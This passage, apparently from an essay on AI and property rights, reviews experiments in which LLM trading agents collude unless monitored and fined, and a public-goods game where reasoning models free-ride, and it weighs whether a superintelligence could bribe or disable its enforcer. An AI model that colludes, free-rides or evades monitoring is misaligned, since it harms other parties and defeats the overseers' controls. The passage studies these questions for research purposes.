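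The agents played under three sets of rules. In the first, they simply tried to make money. In the second, their instructions banned collusion, but nobody enforced the ban. In the third, a program checked for signs of collusion, imposed fines and showed each agent every round whether it was in good standing, under review or being punished. It also showed offenders how to recover their standing.

With no rules, severe collusion appeared in 50% of 90 runs. A written ban did not reliably reduce it, but monitoring and fines cut it to 5.6%, or 5 runs in 90. This difference makes sense for an agent whose job is to maximise profit, because a ban competes with that goal, whereas fines make collusion less profitable.

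The comparison somewhat favors the enforced rules, however, because agents under them got a new notice every round about what the program monitored, whereas the ban was a fixed text. Some of the improvement may have come from the notices, and a fourth group with notices but no fines would have helped to separate the two effects. Written bans also did some good in the experiments on cheating and insider trading. Finally, the market had an enforcer that the agents could not bribe or disable, and Kolt and Chesterman doubt that people would have one against a superintelligence.

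*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) removes the dependable enforcer and lets the agents punish each other. Each agent receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common pool, which grows and is shared among everyone. If the pool grows by 60% and ten agents share it, an agent gets back only 0.16 tokens for each one it contributes, so it does best by contributing nothing. But if all ten contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if no one contributes.

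Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group whose members can reward and punish one another and a group where they can't. An agent pays one token for each unit of reward or punishment it gives, so members are tempted to leave enforcement to others, as in Grace's majority.

Some models reached a high level of cooperation and maintained it. Others cooperated less over time, or kept to a fixed strategy whatever happened. Surprisingly, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting, did badly. OpenAI's o1 models struggled to cooperate, while some simpler models cooperated consistently. People learn to cooperate in this game. When Özgür Gürerk and colleagues ran a version with human players in 2006, only about a third chose the group with punishments at first, but over 90% had joined it by the end.

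This result is only weak evidence against the argument from first principles that clever, self-interested agents will see the value of enforcement. The o1 models date from 2024, and newer reasoning models might do better. Free-riding can also be the clever choice in a short game, but the argument is about agents that expect to own things for decades.

The agents in these experiments owned nothing, a fine was only a number in the text they read, and people could switch them off at any time. They had also learned from human writing, which is full of courts, guilt and thieves who suffer for their crimes, so an agent that respects property may be imitating people rather than protecting its own interests. The results provide evidence about built-in obedience and penalties, but very little about whether powerful AIs would keep a legal order because it served their own interests.

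A closer test would give long-lived agents money they could keep and spend, and weaker neighbours they could rob. The agents would also have to pay for the court, and could close it or stop it from hearing the neighbours' cases. Even then, the agents might guess that they were in an experiment that the people running it could stop at any time.
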